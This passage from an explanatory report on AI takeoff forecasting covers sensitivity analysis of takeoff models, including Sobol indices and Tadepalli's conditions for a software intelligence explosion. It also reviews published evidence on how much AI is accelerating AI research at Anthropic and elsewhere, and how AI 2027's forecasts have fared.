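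Elasticities describe small changes and can badly understate the effect of large ones. In the worked case, physical compute supplies 58% of the speed, and takeoff would last 8.4 years if its growth stopped. Simply scaling up its elasticity would give only 5.5 years, a 58% increase over the baseline.

They also change when progress accelerates. The next table uses the earlier formula for a takeoff driven by software alone, with a distance of 4 OOMs and λ = 0.5. Each entry is the percentage change in takeoff time when the input rises by 1%.

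| Returns to research (r) | Distance | Initial speed | r itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +6.9 | −1 | −9.9 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −2.3 |
| 1.2 | +0.66 | −1 | −1.7 |
| 3.6 | +0.12 | −1 | −0.34 |

When r is 0.4, the last order of magnitude is by far the slowest, so a little extra distance adds a lot of time, but it adds very little when r is 3.6. Of the three inputs, the initial speed matters least at the low end of the published range for r and most at the high end.

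### How much uncertainty each input causes

An input contributes a lot of uncertainty if the answer is sensitive to it and nobody knows its value well. When takeoff time is a product or ratio of independent log-normal inputs, its variance in logarithms is a sum with one term for each input:

contribution of an input = (elasticity × log-spread)²

The inputs to the hand-worked distribution are distance, speed and a speed-up of all progress. Each has an elasticity of 1 or −1, so its contribution is its squared log-spread. Distance contributes 0.1776 out of a total of 0.4368, or 41%. The speed-up also contributes 41%, and speed contributes 19%.

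An input with a low elasticity can be unimportant even if it is poorly known. If hardware efficiency's growth rate in the worked case were uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction, as the distance is, it would contribute only 0.003, because its elasticity is −0.13. With the same range, software's growth rate would contribute almost 11 times as much, because its elasticity is 3.3 times as large and the formula squares it.

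A factor's share of the variance can overstate how much learning its value would improve the forecast. If we learned that the distance is exactly 4 OOMs, 41% of the variance would disappear, but the log-spread would shrink by only 23%, from 0.66 to 0.51. The 90% interval for takeoff time would narrow from 0.59–5.2 years to 0.76–4.0 years.

The shares also stop adding up to 100% when inputs are correlated, because learning one input then gives information about another. With a correlation of −0.5 between distance and speed-up, learning either one alone would remove 65% of the variance and learning the speed alone would remove 13%, so the three shares add up to 143%.

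### One-at-a-time tests and Sobol indices

Most takeoff models are too complicated for this formula. The simplest alternative is a one-at-a-time test. The modeller sets every input to its central value, moves one input from the low end of its range to the high end, and records how much the result changes. This test takes few runs and is easy to understand, but it covers only a small part of the possible combinations of inputs because the other inputs stay at their central values.

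Testing inputs one at a time is a problem when they interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose an intelligence explosion requires two independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, and neither holds in the modeller's central case. Changing either one alone still gives no explosion, so a modeller who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

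A Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', comes from varying all the inputs together. The first-order index of an input is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value and nothing else:

first-order index = 1 − (average variance after learning the input ÷ variance before)

To estimate an input's index, a modeller can run the model many times in pairs, using the same value of that input for both runs in a pair but redrawing all the others. The correlation between the paired results is the estimate. If the results agree closely even though the other inputs have changed, the chosen input explains most of the variation.

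In the example with two conditions, each has a first-order index of one-third. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, since knowing that one condition holds doesn't settle whether an explosion happens. An input's total index includes its interactions as well as its first-order index. It measures the share of variance that would remain if someone knew every other input. Here each condition's total index is two-thirds. Total indices can add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every input involved in it.

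The indices also depend on whether takeoff time is measured in years or on a log scale. For the logarithm of takeoff time in the hand-worked case, the first-order indices are the shares already given, and there is no interaction. For takeoff time in years, they fall to 35% for distance, 35% for the speed-up and 16% for speed. Interactions account for the other 14%, because a long distance adds more years when progress is slow.

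*The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper on the field, lists several uses for ranking inputs, including finding inputs that a modeller can safely fix and identifying where new data would reduce uncertainty most. A modeller has good reason to fix an input when its total index is near zero, but not when only its first-order index is, because the input could still matter through interactions.

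### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli used Sobol indices to study whether a software intelligence explosion would occur. In his model, AI progress speeds up AI research in two ways. More capable AI can perform a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already performs. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

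He shows that an explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. With his central value of 0.61 for σ, AI that performs half of all research tasks could multiply research output at most sixfold, however much AI labour is available. If AI performs 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, AI labour is spread over more tasks but never grows.

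Each condition compares a growth rate with the growth of research staff, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth in running efficiency ÷ growth in research staff

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share of work ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research staff)

The efficiency returns are r, measured with the efficiency of running AI instead of training it. The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks and which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work, which is 60% in his baseline estimate. He then counts only the growth in time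 horizons that comes from software.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in running efficiency | 0.92 a year | 0.42 to 2.02 | Log-normal |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 a year | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 a year | 1.57 to 2.36 | Log-normal |
| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform |
| Tail index (how quickly long tasks become rare) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform |
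| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform |

The growth rates are in natural logarithms. At the baseline values, the efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45, so both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition only barely does. In 200,000 random draws, the efficiency condition held 56% of the time and the capability condition 85%. Both held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

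The capability condition fails in 15% of draws, but testing one input at a time would miss these failures. Moving any single input to the worst end of its range still leaves the capability returns at 1.35 or higher. The failures come from combinations of inputs, such as a tail index of 0.52 with σ at zero, which lowers the capability returns to 0.53.

One column of the next table gives Tadepalli's first-order indices for whether an explosion occurs. The other two come from applying the variance formula to his ranges, and show how much each factor contributes to the variance of the logarithm of each ratio.

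| Input | Whether an explosion occurs | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in running efficiency | 45% | 85% | – |
| Growth in research staff | 11% | 15% | 6% |
| Tail index | 2% | – | 30% |
| σ | 2% | – | 49% |
| Software's share | 1% | – | 12% |
| Growth in time horizon | 0% | – | 2% |

Uncertainty about σ causes half the variance in the capability returns but hardly affects whether an explosion occurs. The capability returns are usually well above 1, so even a large error in them rarely changes the outcome. The efficiency returns are close to 1 and are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the draws with efficiency progress in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

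The indices in the first column add up to 61%, so interactions cause the remaining 39%. Tadepalli also finds that learning all the inputs except efficiency progress would remove 24% of the variance. The total index of efficiency progress is therefore 76%, much higher than its first-order index of 45%. The higher figure strengthens his conclusion that better measurements of efficiency progress would do the most to settle whether an explosion is plausible.

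His range for efficiency progress may even be too narrow. He combines four estimates that run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, but sets the width of the distribution by averaging the uncertainty reported within each study, which ignores the disagreement between studies. The estimate of 0.09 is far below the resulting range. The tail index is also weakly supported, because he fits it to only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the index from 1.31 to 0.52.

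### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli warns that 49% is only the share of draws in which both conditions held. He chose the input distributions to span the published evidence, and they don't represent anyone's considered beliefs. He adds that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model is right, and that they describe past AI development.

The percentage also depends on choices he could easily have made differently. His model requires an estimate of running efficiency, but he gives only half the weight to one, from Gundlach and colleagues, and divides the rest among three estimates of training efficiency. Using the Gundlach estimate alone, with the same spread, would raise the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 76%. Counting compute for experiments as a research input, with everything else at baseline, would lower the efficiency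 returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

His advice to policymakers is also complicated by how close the result is to the threshold. He suggests that someone who wants to prevent an explosion could limit efficiency progress, and calculates that lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough at baseline. But his 95% interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the necessary reduction would range from none at the bottom of the interval to 60% at the top.

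His ranking is for a yes-or-no outcome, so it does not apply to takeoff time. The initial speed-up from AI doesn't appear in either condition, so it accounts for none of the variance in his outcome, but doubling it would halve the length of a takeoff driven by software alone.

### Rankings from two other models

Davidson did study takeoff time. He moved each input of his 2023 model from a conservative value to an aggressive one, holding the others fixed, and ranked the seven most important:

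1. the compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks
2. the distance between his milestones
3. how much researchers duplicate one another's work
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how much the remaining human tasks slow research
7. how far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanies the report, describes this measurement of how much each factor matters as a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Epoch AI was in a good position to judge because it wrote the model's code.

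Davidson gives two reasons why the training requirement matters so much. First, if advanced AI needs little more compute than today's largest training run, the distance to it cannot be long. Second, if the requirement is that low, developers would still be using a small share of the world's chips for training when takeoff began, so they could speed up progress by quickly raising that share. A test that holds the distance fixed can measure only the second effect.

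Such a test can also produce impossible scenarios. Lowering the training requirement to 10²⁸ FLOP while keeping the distance at 4 OOMs would put the start of takeoff at 10²⁴ FLOP. When Davidson wrote, developers had already completed a training run three times that size, yet AI could not readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. His Monte Carlo simulation avoids many such cases by correlating the inputs and redrawing combinations that contradict present conditions, although he suspects he made the correlations too strong.

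In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, different inputs matter most before and after takeoff begins. The date of the Automated Coder depends most on how quickly METR's time horizon is doubling, whether each doubling is easier than the last, and how long a time horizon the milestone requires. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Several other inputs could also lengthen that period to more than six and a half years, including how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows research.

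An input can affect takeoff time indirectly. The AI Futures Project's model uses time horizons only to estimate when the Automated Coder arrives, but a reader noticed that changing how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets also lengthened the takeoff that follows, from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the model's developers then delayed the Automated Coder by about the same amount by lengthening the current doubling time instead. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases, probably because compute grows more slowly in later years, so a takeoff that starts later takes longer. Without the second test, someone could have concluded that time horizons drive progress during takeoff.

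### Why the rankings differ

| Model | Result studied | Most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100% | Training requirement, then distance |
| AI Futures Project | Date of the Automated Coder | Growth of time horizons and the horizon required |
| AI Futures Project | Years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence | Improvement in research taste |
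| Tadepalli | Whether an explosion occurs | Growth in running efficiency |

These rankings are compatible because they apply to different results. Kwa finds that the speed of automation and β matter most for yet another result, the date when AI has automated 99% of AI research. An input can even push two results in opposite directions. In Davidson's model, if the training requirement stays the same, a longer distance makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because the earlier milestone becomes easier to reach and AI starts speeding up research earlier.

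The choice of milestones has a similar effect. When Davidson reran his simulation with a lower training requirement, the median takeoff time fell by 41% for tasks across the economy, but by only 14%, from 4.3 years to 3.7, for tasks in software and hardware research. The training requirement therefore matters much less when takeoff is measured by the automation of research.

Any ranking by uncertainty also depends on how wide the modeller makes the input ranges. The software-only formula is again an example, with a distance of 4 OOMs, λ at 0.5, and Forethought's ranges of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up and 0.4 to 3.6 for r. With these inputs, r causes about 80% of the variance in the logarithm of takeoff time, and the initial speed-up causes the other 20%. If the modeller is confident that r is at least 1 and raises the bottom of its range to 1, r's share drops to about 15% and the speed-up's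 rises to 85%. Researchers who disagree about the lower limit of r will therefore disagree about what to measure next.

A ranking also leaves out any input that the model omits. Tadepalli's model omits compute for experiments, so it could not have appeared in his results. His model also treats AI that chooses experiments better than any human as merely more efficient at that task, so research taste could not have come first.

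### Treating the equation as an input

These rankings leave out uncertainty about the equations, which stay the same in every run. An index of 45% is a share of the variance within one model. If the equations might have the wrong form, the total uncertainty is larger and each input's share of it is probably smaller.

A modeller can include some of this uncertainty by drawing the equation at random along with the parameter values. The previous section compared three equations for software growth that give the same rate and acceleration today but diverge later. Suppose each is equally likely, r is fixed at 3.6, and the initial speed-up again ranges from 2 to 32. Over 4 OOMs, the choice of equation accounts for about 12% of the variance in the logarithm of takeoff time. Over 12 OOMs, it accounts for about 42%, nearly as much as the initial speed-up.

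These percentages depend on which equations the modeller chooses to include and how likely they judge each one to be. Adding an equation in which a minimum training time or a shortage of compute slows progress would raise the share further. The calculation leaves out equations that nobody has thought of.

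## Checking a model against observed progress

Past growth in AI capabilities is a weak test of a takeoff model. AI contributed very little to AI research for nearly all of the historical record, so models with very different assumptions about research feedback can fit that record equally well.

Suppose that in two versions of the worked case, AI makes software progress 10% faster when takeoff starts. With each OOM of effective compute, that extra 10% doubles in the weak-feedback version and grows fivefold in the strong-feedback version. Projected backwards, the two versions differ by only 0.03 OOMs over all past progress, or about 11 days of progress, whereas estimates of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone differ by 1.5 OOMs.

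| Progress since takeoff started | Speed-up (m), weak feedback | Speed-up (m), strong feedback | Time taken, weak feedback | Time taken, strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 OOMs | 1.1 | 1.1 | – | – |
| 1 OOM | 1.2 | 1.5 | 9.9 months | 9.5 months |
| 2 OOMs | 1.4 | 3.5 | 19 months | 17 months |
| 4 OOMs | 2.6 | 64 | 35 months | 21 months |

The two versions complete the first OOM less than two weeks apart, but by then their speed-ups already differ. A developer who accurately measured the speed-up with each new model could therefore tell the versions apart well before they could from the capability trend. A single measurement would not be enough, because both versions start with a speed-up of 1.1.

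Progress at fixed compute is the other useful observation, because it shows how much software improves without larger training runs. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If AI progress were speeding up AI research, yearly gains on a test like this should grow. Past gains could still understate what is possible, since companies whose compute keeps growing have little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs. Under a long-lasting limit on compute, they or their AI systems might search harder for such algorithms.

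### How strong the feedback has to be

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps its developers a little to AI that builds its successor alone. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and define "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as staff and training compute stop growing. This acceleration does not have to last, so it is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time.

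Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (rise in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of software progress) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and software progress in natural logarithms. They set the third quantity, the number of index points gained per unit of log software, at 6.5, so a tenfold gain in software adds about 15 points. They use estimates that software quality and research input both roughly triple each year, so r is 1. The condition then holds if each extra point of capability raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

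The middle quantity is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point, compounded, so the feedback does not yet appear strong enough to sustain itself.

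That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If software improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research input still triples, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. The inputs are at least as likely to be wrong in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and it describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third and compute two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the gain in research effort is 3% per point, about a fifth of the original threshold.

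The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the current rate. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17%, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

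### What the laboratories have measured

Most of the evidence about AI's contribution to research comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

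The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. Self-reports like this can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers.

Anthropic also repeats some tests with each new model, which is more useful for estimating a trend. In one test, the model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred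 the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. When Anthropic used moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according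 to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's data on how often its models complete real research tasks without human help. The models succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the period as a whole. On METR's coding tests, Mythos Preview had reached three hours at the same success rate, though Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

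Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. This suggests that researchers find the models valuable, but it measures an input to research. If software progress did not speed up to match, the extra compute would mean a lower r.

### Why these figures are not the speed-up

Estimating m, the speed-up of software progress, from any of these figures requires a model of bottlenecks, because speeding up one part of research leaves the other parts as slow as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, for example, engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

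The table converts four published figures into values of m. The assumptions are illustrative, and no company has published the data needed to check them.

| Published figure | Assumption about the rest of research | Implied m |
|---|---|---|
| 52-fold speed-up of training code | This kind of task took 5% of research time | 1.05 |
| 8 times as much code per engineer | Coding took a quarter of research time | 1.3 |
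| Claude leads 26% of the work | That work now takes no time | 1.4 |
| Staff are 4 times as productive | Labour has a weight of one-third, and compute is fixed | 1.6 |

The largest published figure gives the smallest m. The value of m also depends heavily on the assumptions. If coding had taken half of research time instead of a quarter, eight times as much code would imply an m of 1.8.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to replace such assumptions with data. Companies could publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, on which there is almost no public data. They could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled the number of researchers, the amount of compute, or both. If doubling only the researchers would raise progress by 25%, for example, the exponent on labour would be about 0.32, close to the one-third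 in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a METR experiment that directly compares the returns to human and AI research. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. Each 1% improvement costs an estimated $2,500 in human effort. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If research in general works this way, running many more agents would raise m much less than their early success suggests, although one small, heavily optimised task is limited evidence that it does.

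### Has progress accelerated?

A modeller can avoid converting these figures by measuring the overall rate of progress and asking how much of any change came from AI. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models, and published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the report's main figure is that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

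METR judges that progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be from 1.3 to 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In the worked case, doubling the total speed adds 1.14 OOMs a year. If 80% of that came from AI's effect on software, software growth would rise from 0.48 to 1.39 OOMs a year, so m would be 2.9. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives an m between 1.6 and 4.8.

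Those values are far below the gains staff reported. In informal polls that October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. With a weight of one-third on labour, a 12-fold gain would give an m of 2.3, which is consistent with METR's range.

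Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He promised a separate analysis by the company. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

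Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that affect the economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. An acceleration could also be temporary. For example, if AI mainly improves one component of training that is already 50% efficient, that component can contribute at most one more doubling.

Naam's essay, published in September before METR's report, argued that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam also argued that there is no sign that AI progress is accelerating. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last.

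METR's report is the best answer to Naam so far, largely because it includes models the public has not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could support a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. The estimated acceleration also rose as Anthropic tested newer models, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and then 1.9 in METR's report.

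It is less clear that the rate is still rising. METR's figure compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate since, so it would look much the same if the rate had doubled once and then held steady. The choice of dividing date can also change the result. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* compares two of Anthropic's earlier estimates, made when Mythos Preview was the newest model. Dividing the record at Claude Opus 4.5 gave an acceleration of 1.86, while dividing at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 4.28.

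So Naam's claim that there is no acceleration looks wrong, at least for Anthropic, but his doubts about a self-sustaining loop remain reasonable. The numbers of chips and staff were still growing throughout the period METR studied, so a doubling does not show that progress would keep accelerating if that growth stopped.

### How dated forecasts have fared

A forecast made in advance tests a model better than a fit to old data does, because nobody can adjust the model to match what happened. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo compare their scenario with events up to the end of 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), and conclude that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the forecast pace.

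That summary depends on how they combine the results. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but 7 of the 15 are about compute, so the forecasters preferred to average by category. Results also varied widely:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, was 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with a forecast of 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.
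- METR's time horizon at 80% reliability moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the one the group had published, which contained an error.

The forecast that bears most directly on takeoff is how much AI speeds up software research. In February, the speed-up was well behind the forecast, with a score of 17%. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters attributed this score mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start, rather than to slow improvement since.

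By November the comparison looked very different. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. In the worked case, METR's central estimate implies a 2.9-fold speed-up by October, and Mowshowitz also judges progress to be several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison changed partly because the February grade relied on the forecasters' own estimates of AI's help, while METR used benchmark scores. Other forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

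The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when takeoff starts moved later during 2025, then earlier in its April 2026 update. *AI 2027* describes a takeoff that lasts through 2027. The grading also includes an extrapolation to takeoff, which at 65% of that pace would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Stretching the takeoff this way assumes that if a scenario ran too fast before AI contributed much to research, it would run too fast by the same proportion afterwards. The 2025 data cannot test this assumption. In the example at the start of this section, both versions would have got the same grade for the year before takeoff, even though one takeoff lasts 35 months and the other 21.
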